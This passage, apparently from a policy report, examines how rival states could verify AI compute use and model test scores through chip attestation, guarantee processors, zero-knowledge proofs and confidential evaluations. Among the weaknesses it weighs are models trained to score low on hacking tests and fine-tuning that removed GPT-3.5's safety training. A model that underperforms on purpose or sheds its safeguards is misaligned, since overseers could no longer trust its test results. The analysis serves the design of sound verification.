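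The start-up Lucid Computing is testing a different combination of methods. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project at a government-funded research institute, using two servers with eight H100s each. The company wants to verify where the chips are, how their operator uses them and which model is loaded on them. Unlike the other designs, this one includes independent attacks, which the institute carries out according to a plan that Lucid doesn't see in advance. The results will be public even if the system fails.

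Lucid's first set-up, however, relies on signed reports from the hardware, power readings and summaries of network activity. It doesn't re-run computations or keep a full copy of the traffic, though Lucid plans to add trial versions of re-execution later. Lucid also aims to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10%, which is still too imprecise for the running example.

Lucid Computing also relays Amodo's assessment that re-execution algorithms have made significant progress, but that work on securing the verification servers and making sure taps are installed correctly is behind schedule. According to Amodo, nobody had begun attacking a complete re-execution system to find its weaknesses. Lucid considers scaling from its 16 chips to 100,000 an unsolved problem, and expects the number of devices and checking their installation to be the hardest parts.

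## Chips that report on their own use

Power probes and network taps measure a chip from outside, so the verifier must infer what the chip computed. A chip can also record its own work and sign the record with a secret key, and Lucid Computing's first set-up relies on such reports. These reports can be much more specific than outside measurements, because the chip handles all the code and data in a job. But a company in one of the two states probably designed the chip, and the prover keeps the chip in its own building.

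### One signed statement

Suppose a state in the running example declares a training run and offers signed statements from its chips as evidence. One of those statements might come about like this:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer permanently stores a private key in the chip and certifies the matching public key. Only the private key can sign statements, but anyone can check them with the public key.
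2. When the chip starts, secure boot checks that its firmware, the low-level software that controls it, carries the manufacturer's signature. The chip refuses to run any other firmware.
3. The machine loads the training program and the data, and computes a hash of each, as well as of the firmware.
4. The verifier sends a random number, so that the prover can't pass off an old statement as a new one.
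5. The chip signs the hashes and the random number together. This signed statement is an attestation.
6. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and makes sure that nobody has cancelled the key. It then compares the hashes with those of the firmware and program that both states approved. If everything matches, it accepts the statement.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that Nvidia's H100 already has the factory key, secure boot and attestation. However, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software uses attestation only on later generations. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, report that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were working on extending attestation into a record of how a developer trained a model. An auditor with complete logs of the software and data could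 check those logs against the signatures.

A state won't hand those logs to a rival, but confidential computing can let the rival check them without seeing them. The two sides first read the code of a checking program and agree to use it. Each then supplies its secrets, such as the prover's records or the verifier's test questions, in encrypted form. The hardware decrypts them only for the agreed program, and a signature confirms that the result came from that program. As with the sealed cluster for re-execution, the prover can insist that the program output only a pass or a fail.

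Baker and colleagues note that Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all built or announced versions of confidential computing, and that the UK's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a 2026 article on cryptographic proofs, the main trade-off is that the method is fast but its users have to trust the hardware vendor.

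### What the statement shows

An accepted statement shows that an approved program ran on a particular chip with data that matches the hashes, but other chips could still have run something else. In the running example, 8,000 of the 100,000 chips could complete an undeclared run at the threshold within a year while the other 92,000 produced accurate statements.

A statement about one job doesn't show what else the chip did that day. The owner could run the approved program for an hour, then restart the chip with different software and produce no statement about the second job. Baker and colleagues suggest using firmware that records every job and that the owner can't switch off. The chip could also contain a counter that goes up with every clock cycle the chip runs without approved firmware. If the counters on all 100,000 declared chips were still at zero after a year, a verifier that trusted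 them would know that those chips had never run without approved firmware. The verifier would still have to look for undeclared chips by other means.

A statement also doesn't show that the program is harmless. The hash identifies the program, but somebody has to read the code and decide what it could do. Sometimes even that isn't enough. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that searches software for security holes. The computation is the same whether the owner wants to repair the holes or exploit them.

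### A second processor beside the chip

Petrie and colleagues propose that a separate device do the checking. In their design, a small "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and outside systems, and a sealed enclosure protects both. They call the combination a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the work.

The guarantee processor can monitor the data and instructions that enter and leave the AI chip, and some of what happens inside it. It records this information, encrypts it and signs claims about it. Guarantee processors on thousands of chips could combine their records. The verifier might then receive a single signed claim that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, without learning the exact figure or anything about the model's design.

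The guarantee processor can check some of what the AI chip reports by repeating a sample of the chip's calculations. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have 192 computing blocks. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the guarantee processor would need about 1/192 of the whole chip's computing power to double-check one block continuously.

A guarantee processor that is separate from the AI chip can be simple enough for outsiders to study, and its design can be published, whereas an AI chip is very complicated and full of trade secrets. A different company can also make the guarantee processor. It may even be possible to add one to existing servers by replacing the network card, which already handles traffic between servers. Amazon uses its own network cards in some Nvidia systems.

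The guarantees are "flexible" because the parties can update the checks as AI changes. A guarantee processor could start by adding up FLOP and later confirm that developers had run a particular safety test, whereas a counter built into the silicon would always count the same thing.

Petrie and Aarne want the extra hardware to ordinarily add no more than 1% to 2% to the cost of a data centre. They think owners might accept 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with high-level political support. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through another processor.

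### Reporting and blocking

A FlexHEG could report what a chip has done, and it could also enforce rules by blocking forbidden work. Petrie and colleagues treat enforcement as optional, and it needs different hardware from reporting. For reporting, the enclosure only has to show afterwards that someone has opened it. An enclosure used for enforcement has to react immediately, for instance by blowing microscopic fuses that disable the chip, because otherwise the owner could break it open and keep using the chip without the rules.

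Blocking does have a big advantage over reporting, which covers only the chips that the verifier knows about. A chip that blocks forbidden work will block it even in a secret data centre. Blocking also makes promises about the future more credible. If a state that had promised not to train above some limit threw out the inspectors, its chips would still enforce the limit.

The obvious danger is that somebody else could switch off a country's computers. Many proposals require the chip's owner to renew a licence regularly. In one scheme Ansari describes, a chip with an expired licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. Whoever issues the licences could withhold them in a trade dispute, or a thief could steal the signing keys. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse".

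They suggest that several major states should have to approve any rule. This would help, but a lot depends on the voting rule. If every state has to approve each licence, any one of them can shut down another's chips by doing nothing. If every state has to agree before a licence lapses, the chip owner's government can veto enforcement against itself. A majority vote avoids both problems when there are many parties, though most of them could then act together against the rest. With only two parties, a majority requires both, so both problems remain. Ansari found no detailed design for sharing this authority.

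Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which a small set of the prover's own chips issues the licences and the verifier monitors all communication with those chips. The verifier would learn about every licence but couldn't refuse one. This would still give some protection against secret data centres, since chips there would need licences too.

The two states in the running example don't need chips that can block training, because their agreement allows all training. Petrie and colleagues argue that a system without enforcement gives states no new coercive power, which is a good reason for rivals to start with reporting. The choice between reporting and blocking would be harder if the agreement capped training, as the MIRI draft does.

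### Why a rival might not believe the chip

Consider an American data centre that offers China signed statements from Nvidia's chips.

The keys come from Nvidia, an American manufacturer, so Chinese officials would have to believe that it had kept no copies and that the US government had not obtained any. Nvidia also signs the firmware, so it could approve a version that misreports the chip's work. If the data centre were in China, American officials would have less reason to worry about false statements from the manufacturer, but China would have to worry that the chips contained a hidden way to spy on its work or shut it down. With Huawei's chips, the two countries' concerns would be reversed.

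China can't settle the matter by inspecting the chips either. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, and a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Technicians have to strip away the upper layers to see the lower ones, which destroys the chip. Somebody could also have made a malicious change during design, manufacturing or packaging. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

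If inspectors found a flaw, the manufacturer could correct some firmware with an update, but not the circuits or the first instructions a chip runs when it starts, which are often in memory that nobody can rewrite. Fixing flaws in those parts would require replacing the chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At that price, replacing the 100,000 chips in the running example would cost $3 billion, and the states would need another way to monitor the cluster until the new ones arrived.

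If China can't rule out a stolen key, a hidden change or a permanent flaw, a valid signature shows only that the statement came from someone who had the key.

### When the prover owns the building

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken current confidential-computing products. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI companies from the most capable foreign spies, notes that chip vendors exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against. This may be tolerable for cloud customers, who mostly want protection from hackers and from other customers. A cloud company that took its servers apart to steal data would risk its business.

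Under an agreement between rival states, the owner of the building is the party under suspicion. It can study the chips unobserved for years, using a national laboratory's equipment. A verifier who relied only on attestation would be trusting the product in a situation that the vendor excludes.

The attack also has to work on enough chips. Ansari argues that even a powerful state couldn't economically open and modify thousands of chips one by one, and considers supply-chain sabotage a more serious danger because it affects a whole production run. If a state had to modify 8,000 chips for its hidden run and each took a specialist a week, the work would take more than 150 years of labour. But if the attack took ten minutes per chip, or worked through software on every chip at once, the number of chips would offer little protection. Baker and colleagues note that individual researchers with small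 budgets have repeatedly got around the hardware security of leading companies, so a verifier shouldn't assume that attacks will be slow or expensive.

### Making the chip easier to believe

The states could inspect the design together. Petrie and colleagues suggest sharing the design documents and source code and going through each decision with the other side's experts, who would investigate anything that looked suspicious. The manufacturer would have to reveal valuable secrets, although Baker and colleagues observe that thieves have reportedly taken many already. The parties could also transfer the authority to sign firmware from the manufacturer to someone they both choose. All this would be much easier for a guarantee processor than for a complete AI chip, especially since engineers can start from open designs such as OpenTitan.

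Even if the agreed design is good, the factory may not have followed it. To check, the verifier could choose chips at random, have technicians strip them layer by layer under an electron microscope, and compare the images with the design. As with traffic records, a small sample is enough. If 8% of the chips in the example cluster had altered circuits, a sample of 36 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. Destroying those 36 chips would cost about $1.1 million, a small amount for a $3 billion cluster. However, this assumes that the technicians would recognise an altered chip. The inspection also wouldn't reveal a flaw in the agreed design, because every chip would have the flaw and still match the drawings.

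Tamper-evident enclosures protect the chips after inspectors have approved them. An enclosure can surround one chip, a server or a whole rack. The simplest version uses seals and cameras like those nuclear inspectors use. Petrie and Aarne also describe a more elaborate version with a conductive mesh in its wall. The device derives its secret key from the mesh's electrical properties, so cutting the mesh destroys the key, and the chip can no longer sign valid statements.

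Such enclosures aren't perfect. Petrie and Aarne mention that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but they doubt that anyone could do this to a large share of the chips in a data centre without leaving traces. Ansari also considers tamper evidence the right standard for a treaty, comparing it to the IAEA's methods, which are meant to reveal cheating rather than physically prevent it. Some enclosures destroy the secrets they hold when someone opens them, and four products have the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard. But these protect small security processors, which produce far less heat than AI chips, and it is unclear whether even these products would withstand an attack by a state.

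The enclosures would work better in a building that the prover didn't fully control. Scher and Thiergart propose that both sides monitor the entrances to data centres, and think this could be ready in less than two years. The guards would be there to stop anyone from removing chips, but they could also notice equipment for opening the enclosures. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also suggests that the parties build and guard data centres together.

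Engineers can also try to avoid relying on a processor that both sides must trust. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, which would run the same instructions and vote on the result. One compromised processor couldn't change the outcome, but Petrie and Aarne warn that more processors give a saboteur more chances to disrupt the chip. The Secure Gateway Device also avoids the need for shared trust, but it monitors only what crosses the cluster's boundary.

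These measures cover different weaknesses, and a state would probably need several of them before it relied on reports from a rival's chips for anything important. For now, signed statements are most useful alongside other evidence, because a prover who forged them would also have to make the power readings and network records match.

### What exists and what needs new chips

Ansari's April 2026 paper rates 20 hardware-related mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". The table shows those that involve features of the chip or an attached device. The last column combines Ansari's descriptions with Petrie and Aarne's.

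| Feature | Readiness | Would it need new chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation based on today's commercial products | Near-term | No |
| Attestation that could withstand a hostile state | Needs research | Probably |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | Needs research | Yes, for a counter that resists tampering |
| FlexHEG | Needs research | Yes if built in; some versions could go into existing servers |
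| Off-switches inside the chip | Needs research | Yes |
| Training that starts only after several states have signed | Speculative | Unclear, since no prototype exists |

The H100 can already count its operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding bugs, and their readings pass through firmware that an owner might manipulate. Ansari finds the same pattern across the whole list, with the mechanisms that work today mostly suiting a government regulating its own companies and the ones that would help most with a treaty being the least developed. Physical inspection is an exception because it is both useful for a treaty and available now.

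The ratings are one author's reading of the published literature, some of which is old. Ansari says that Nvidia's confidential computing works on only one AI chip at a time, which would rule out any large training run, citing an April 2025 report by Petrie and colleagues that also said Nvidia intended to remove the limit in its next generation. Thiergart and colleagues describe a different weakness in that generation, Blackwell, which depends on the server's main processor to isolate the AI chip's memory and verify its code. An owner who compromised the main processor could therefore undermine the AI chip's protection too.

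Replacing the world's chips would take years. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the new chips and another four years to deploy them widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years. They allow one to four years to change all the leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to make the previous generation useless for frontier development. If manufacturers began at the start of 2027, Petrie and Aarne's estimate would put completion between late 2030 and late 2034.

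Even then, the old chips could still reach a fixed threshold, so a verifier would have to monitor them from outside until they wore out or their owners scrapped them.

Ansari adds that waiting could make the task harder. Governments can demand new security features because so few companies make advanced chips. In Ansari's scenarios, this leverage fades between about 2032 and 2036, as more countries learn to make the chips and developers get better at training across many small sites.

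Retrofitting would be faster. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the big data centres planned for this decade. That now looks very unlikely, since Ansari reports that nobody has manufactured the design or tested it against physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne do mention a prototype that measures power use. Experts disagree about whether such hardware can ever satisfy rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board heard estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

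AI companies may pay for some of the work to protect their own models. Thiergart and colleagues' draft calls for tamper protection, encrypted connections between chips and proof that only authorised code is running, all to stop foreign spies from stealing models. The task force behind it wants companies to be able to reach this level of security by 2028 or 2029, and warns them to approach chip vendors early because new hardware features take years to develop. But these measures are designed to protect a trusted data centre operator from outsiders. A verifier has to guard against the operator itself, so the same chips would still need keys and enclosures that their owner doesn't control.

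## Proving something about a model without revealing it

A signed report from a chip can show that a certain program ran on certain data. But a government worried about a rival's AI usually wants to know about the model itself, such as whether it could help someone break into a power grid. Suppose the two states in the running example add a rule to their agreement that before a developer releases a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, it must show that the model scores below an agreed limit on a test of hacking skill. Checking this falls under Baker and colleagues' subgoal 1.B, verifying that declared work obeys the rules. The developer won't give its weights to a rival government, and the testers may not want the developer to see their questions.

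### What makes a claim verifiable

Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can judge from evidence and arguments. The paper responded to the ethics principles that AI companies had begun to publish, which outsiders could rarely check against what the companies did. They pointed out that passengers trust aircraft because of the technologies, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, rather than the manufacturers' publicity. They also acknowledged that nobody can verify every important claim.

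An agreement between rival states needs a stricter standard for claims about a model. Both sides should know in advance what would make a claim false, and someone who distrusts the claimant should be able to check it. The claim should also be about the system people actually use.

The claim "our model is safe" is too vague to prove, because the two states could keep arguing about what would refute it. A tester with access to the model can check a more precise claim, such as "this model scored below 20% on this test," but "this model" might be a file that nobody outside the company ever uses. The claim "the model serving users is the one we tested" rules this out. It is precise, since two sets of weights either match or don't, but a customer who sees only the answers can't check it. It also doesn't show the other state how the model scored, so the rule in the example needs both the score and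 the match.

### Two balls and a warhead

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and Ben is colour-blind. Anna wants to convince him that the colours differ without telling him which ball is red. Ben holds one ball in each hand, puts both behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. He shows them again, and Anna says whether he swapped them. They repeat this 20 times. If the balls were the same colour, Anna could only guess and would be right half the time, so her chance of getting all 20 right would be about one in a million. If she does get them all right, Ben is convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

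*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, 2014) applies this idea to disarmament. An inspector wants to confirm that an object a state offers for dismantling is a real warhead, but an ordinary X-ray would reveal the secret design. The protocol instead compares the object with a reference warhead. The host fires neutrons through each, and detectors on the far side count how many get through.

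The host secretly loads each detector with a different starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead should bring every detector to about 1,000. For example, if 600 neutrons are expected to reach one detector, the host starts it at 400. With a genuine warhead, the inspector sees the same number everywhere and learns nothing about the warhead's shape or materials. If a fake lets 750 neutrons through to that detector, it reads 1,150 instead.

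A dishonest host might load 250 counts to suit the fake. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector decides at the last moment which set goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the object. If the host has tailored one set to the fake, the inspector has a 50% chance of putting it behind the wrong item. Over ten rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection falls to about one in a thousand. If the host is honest, the starting counts and the pattern of neutrons that get through stay secret.

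The 2014 study relied on simulations. Two years later, a team that included Glaser and Goldston demonstrated the method in a laboratory, using metal cubes instead of warheads. The protocol shows only that the object matches the reference, which could be a fake. Proofs about AI models have a similar weakness.

### Turning a model's answer into a statement

A model's answer is the result of a long calculation, and a developer can prove that it did the calculation correctly. For example, a tiny model with two secret weights might multiply its inputs, 3 and 5, by those weights and add the results. If the weights are 2 and 4, the output is 26. The developer publishes a commitment to the weights, then proves that it knows two numbers that match the commitment and give 26 with these inputs, without revealing the numbers. The output narrows the possible weights, but 7 and 1 would also give 26.

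Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, describe how a developer could prove a test score this way:

1. The auditor announces what it will measure and which scores count as a pass. The developer sets out the model's operations, without the weights, in a form both sides can see.
2. The developer commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test questions and send them.
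4. The developer runs the model and commits to the results of each layer, one of the successive stages of the calculation.
5. Starting with the final score, the two sides work backwards through the layers. At each one, the developer proves that the layer's output follows from its input and the committed weights.
6. The auditor accepts the score if every check succeeds and the score is in the agreed range.

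The order matters because a developer who saw the questions first could adjust the model to suit them.

A layer may involve millions of secret numbers. The auditor can check them because the proof treats a table of numbers as a mathematical curve, and two different curves of this kind agree at only a small share of points. If the developer has changed even one number, its curve will almost certainly be wrong at a point the auditor picks at random, so the auditor only needs to check the value at that point. For operations that don't fit this method, such as exponentials, the developer proves that each input-output pair appears in a public table of correct pairs.

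Ben couldn't convince anyone else by showing them a recording, because he and Anna might have agreed on the swaps beforehand. Cryptographers solve this by replacing the auditor's random choices with a hash of the exchange so far. The proof is then a single file that anyone can check.

### What proofs cost

The table gives figures for four systems. *zkLLM*, from 2024, proves that a hidden model produced a given output. Its figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The figures for the other three come from Liang and colleagues, who compare their own system with *ZKAudit* and *Kaizen*, which prove individual steps of training.

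| Claim | System | Weights in the model | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model produced this output | zkLLM | 7 billion | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds |
| The model got this score on 512 tokens | zkLLMPoT | 1.5 billion | 42 seconds | 21 MB | 0.4 seconds |
| The developer did this training step correctly | ZKAudit | 3.5 million | 328 seconds | 9 kB | 0.006 seconds |
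| The developer did this training step correctly | Kaizen | 10 million | 882 seconds | 1.6 MB | 0.13 seconds |

Checking a proof is quick in every case, so the developer does nearly all the computing. Liang and colleagues estimate that producing a proof would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. Their times are less certain than the others because they added up measurements of separate operations on made-up numbers instead of producing one complete proof.

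Proofs of inference have improved quickly. *Sable* (2026) presents a system that proves the output of a model with 32 billion weights in about 0.02 seconds per token. For each weight and token, it takes between 1/64 and 1/40 of the time zkLLM does. Some of the gain comes from a faster GPU, and the system doesn't yet hide the weights. According to *Sable*, a rival system called FlashProve hides the weights, handles a much larger model and is about equally fast for each weight in use, though its developers worked with only 1,024 tokens at a time.

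*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) covers a model with 70 billion weights, but its system proves the calculations in only a sample of the model's layers, so a false calculation in another layer could go unnoticed. The result for this model also comes from a single run.

Most published proving times come from the systems' developers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports an independent run of zkLLM's public code that took about 25 minutes for 32 layers. zkLLM's developers had reported 13 minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, on different hardware and with different settings. Across the published systems, proving took between about 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token. For the two systems with a published comparison, proving was between 24 and about 1,000 times slower than running the model.

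Slowdowns of this size would still allow a developer to prove a test score. Suppose the hacking test has 1,000 questions, each with 500 tokens of question and answer, and the model has 500 billion weights. If FlashProve's cost grew in proportion to the model:

- 500 billion weights x 0.56 trillionths of a second = 0.28 seconds per token
- 0.28 x 500,000 tokens = 140,000 seconds, or about 39 hours on one GPU

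Even if this figure were ten times too low, a hundred GPUs could finish in about four hours. But a realistic test of hacking skill may let the model work for hours with its own computer, which produces far more than 500 tokens per task. Proving every answer a commercial service gives is not feasible, because even at the lowest of these slowdowns, a cluster would need about 24 others like it to prove everything it did.

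Training is much harder to prove, because each step also includes the backward pass and the update to the weights. Kaizen takes 15 minutes to prove one step for a model with 10 million weights. The 10^26 FLOP run described earlier uses 33 trillion tokens. If each step used 16 million of them, the run would have about two million steps, and Kaizen would need about 56 years to prove them even if the model had only 10 million weights, 50,000 times fewer than it has.

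Liang and colleagues avoid this computation by proving only how the finished model performs. Their proof doesn't show how much computation the training took or what data it used, even though the paper's title includes the phrase "proof of training". It would help with the added rule about test scores, but not with the original duty to declare large runs. For that duty, re-running samples of the training takes far less computation than proving all of it.

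Faster methods often give up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a scheme that checks selected paths through the network and takes only milliseconds. However, each proof contains some of the model's weights, so a verifier could collect a growing share of the model by requesting more proofs.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A valid proof shows only that one set of weights got one score on one set of questions. A state with a weak model and a strong one could commit to the weak one and prove its score honestly. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a study of a public leaderboard on which one leading company privately tested 27 versions of a model and published the best result. On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer could instead publish the lowest result. The agreement could require developers to commit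 to every model above the threshold, but the verifier would need chip counts and compute accounting to know whether they had left any out.

A model may also be capable of more than its score suggests. Committing first keeps the developer from preparing for the exact questions, but the developer could already have trained the model to do badly on anything that resembles a hacking exam. The proof would then confirm a genuine but misleading score. Honest developers can also underestimate a model, because a model that fails with one form of instructions may succeed with another. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one, which is a problem for an agreement that requires low scores.

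Finally, the test may not measure the danger. Baker and colleagues note that even a robustly verified score needs a separate analysis of whether the rule addresses the policy concern. A model could fail a multiple-choice exam on computer security and still be able to break into a real network. Scher and Thiergart consider the science of testing models so immature that many important properties may remain impossible to verify, even if engineers solve the security problems. Cryptography can't fix a bad test, and people might trust the test's score more than they should because the proof is impressive.

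### Hiding the questions as well

In Liang and colleagues' protocol, the developer sees the questions after committing to the weights. It could train its next model on them, so the auditor would need new questions every time. Questions can also leak into training data by accident. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of test material in the training data of about half of 31 models. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be secret because they reveal what a government knows and fears.

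*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that testers without adequate privacy can't easily convince others that their results are independent. In a confidential evaluation, the developer hides the weights and the tester hides the questions. Both sides send these to an enclave, a protected area of a chip that uses confidential computing.

Each side must first approve the code that will handle its secrets, but that code may itself reveal secrets, such as the design of the model it runs. Trask and colleagues propose that each side black out the sensitive parts of its code. The enclave would then confirm that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that none of these can send data out. The tester would know that the hidden code can't copy the questions to the developer, even without knowing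 what it calculates.

The UK's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, tried confidential evaluation in 2024 with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot, which used an H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud. The partners used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of real secrets. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the code. The pilot did not hide the model's design from the tester.

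*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test with real secrets in August. The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are not public. AVERI tested it with questions on weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards, from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own private questions about harmful content in the country. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google couldn't see the questions or the answers, and the testers couldn't see the weights.

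Trask, Messing and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the protection. Replacing all of Google's private code with open components would have taken too much work, so AVERI agreed to run some code that nobody outside Google had inspected. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matched the published source. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

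An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against them. In this pilot, the cloud provider also owned the model. AVERI may reasonably have decided that Google wouldn't risk its reputation to steal test questions. A Chinese tester would have less reason to accept the same arrangement, since the model, chips and cloud would all be American. Rival states would probably need to run the test in a jointly guarded cluster, like the one proposed for re-execution.

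Scale is another problem. The pilot used one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, while a terabyte model with 500 billion weights would need at least 13 such chips. Trask and colleagues name large clusters of chips as their next milestone. But the chips themselves lose less than 5% of their speed inside an enclave, so for a single test score an enclave takes much less computing than a zero-knowledge proof.

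Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave services, is extending the approach with the Brussels think tank Pour Demain. They are working on tests that let an auditor record and alter some of what happens inside a model. Such tests might expose a model that was hiding its abilities, but they would also give the auditor more information about the weights, so the design restricts and monitors what the auditor can export. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also agreed to research confidential evaluation with OpenMined (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*).

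### Is it still the same model?

A commitment can link the test to the model that customers use. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the weights before the test, and the testing program runs only if the weights it receives match. After release, the verifier checks that customers' answers come from weights with the same fingerprint. *NanoZK* (2026) includes such a check in a zero-knowledge system for models about the size of GPT-2. For larger models, Scher and Thiergart suggest using attestation to show that the same code and weights are used in the test and for customers.

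The kind of fingerprint that Liang and colleagues use takes about two minutes to compute per billion weights. For a model with 500 billion weights, it would take 17 to 20 hours on one GPU, but the developer would have to compute it only once for each version.

The verifier can check a small random sample of the answers. It should draw the sample from recorded customer traffic, because the developer might recognise the verifier's own questions and use the approved model only for those.

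Zero-knowledge systems work with whole numbers, so Liang and colleagues prove the score of a rounded copy of the model, which may behave slightly differently from the original. *Sable* specifies how to round at every step. A developer could serve customers with the model rounded this way, and the proof would then cover the model those customers use.

Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further, breaks the match, and the new fingerprint doesn't show whether the change was important. The verifier can't assume that small changes are harmless. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues overcame the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples. The strict solution is to repeat the test after every change. The computation would be practical in an enclave, but the 2024 pilot suggests that approving each test could take longer than running it. The states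 would therefore want to approve the test code once and reuse it.

Some fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small file of extra weights, called an adapter. If the developer committed only to the original file, the fingerprint would still match while the model behaved differently, so the developer would have to commit to the adapter as well. The developer could also try to prove that the fine-tuning followed agreed rules, but *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* puts the slowdown for one such system, VeriLoRA, at about a thousandfold.

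New tools, longer thinking time or new instructions could make a model more capable without changing its weights. For example, a model that can only write text might explain how to attack a network, while the same model with internet access and the ability to run code might carry out the attack. Its fingerprint would be the same in both cases, and its score on a test without tools would be weak evidence of what it could do with them.

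The commitment should therefore cover the whole system the testers examined, including the instructions, tools, safety filters and limits on how long the model may work. With GPT-5.5, this would also have let anyone check whether the released safeguards were the ones the UK institute had tested. But customers can connect a model to their own tools, which the developer can't list in advance. The states would have to decide whether to test the model with the most powerful tools customers are likely to give it, or to accept a score that applies only to the listed tools.

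## Companies and dispersed groups as inspected parties

The rule about hacking tests puts a duty on developers, and private companies develop most frontier AI. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, so if a company secretly trains a large model, a rival government can't accuse the company of breaking the treaty. It can accuse the company's government only if the treaty makes governments responsible for what their companies do.

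Governments can agree to pass national laws that impose the treaty's duties on everyone in their territory. Police, courts and tax inspectors can then help the verifier, but they work for the government under suspicion, which may want its own companies to get ahead. An international body could instead inspect companies directly, although states rarely allow this. The clearest exception is in Europe, where the European Commission's nuclear inspectors have checked privately owned plants for decades. Companies can also sign commitments themselves within weeks, without a parliament's approval, but they can usually withdraw just as quickly.

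### Inspectors in private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines national law with international inspection. Each member state must make chemical weapons a crime for anyone on its territory and for its own citizens anywhere. Each state also sets up a national authority, which collects declarations from chemical companies and passes them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). For example, a company must declare a plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, a First World War poison gas that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

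OPCW inspectors then visit some of the declared plants. Before the pandemic, roughly 5,000 sites were eligible for inspection, and inspectors made about 240 industrial inspections a year. For most of these sites, the state gets five days' notice and the visit lasts no more than a day. The inspectors' chemical analysers can run in a restricted mode that recognises only relevant chemicals, so they don't reveal a company's other products. The sealed cluster for re-execution follows the same principle.

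A member that suspects cheating can also request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The host may then use managed access, which means shielding secrets while still answering the question about compliance. The treaty lists ways to do this:

- removing sensitive papers and covering equipment
- logging off computers
- limiting chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals are present
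- letting inspectors choose some rooms at random instead of seeing all of them

A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way.

An AI data centre could use most of these measures. The host could cover customers' names, turn off the screens and let inspectors choose 50 racks out of 1,000. It would then have to show what those racks had been doing, perhaps with power records and a re-run of sampled work. But inspectors would have no forbidden substance to detect, so they would depend on records, and the records that would show whether the company had complied are often those it most wants to protect.

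The Chemical Weapons Convention is a weaker precedent than its text suggests. As of 2025, no state had ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how managed access would work in a serious dispute. The American law that implements the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. If a company doesn't consent to a visit, officials need a warrant. Legislators could weaken an AI agreement in the same way when they pass the laws that implement it.

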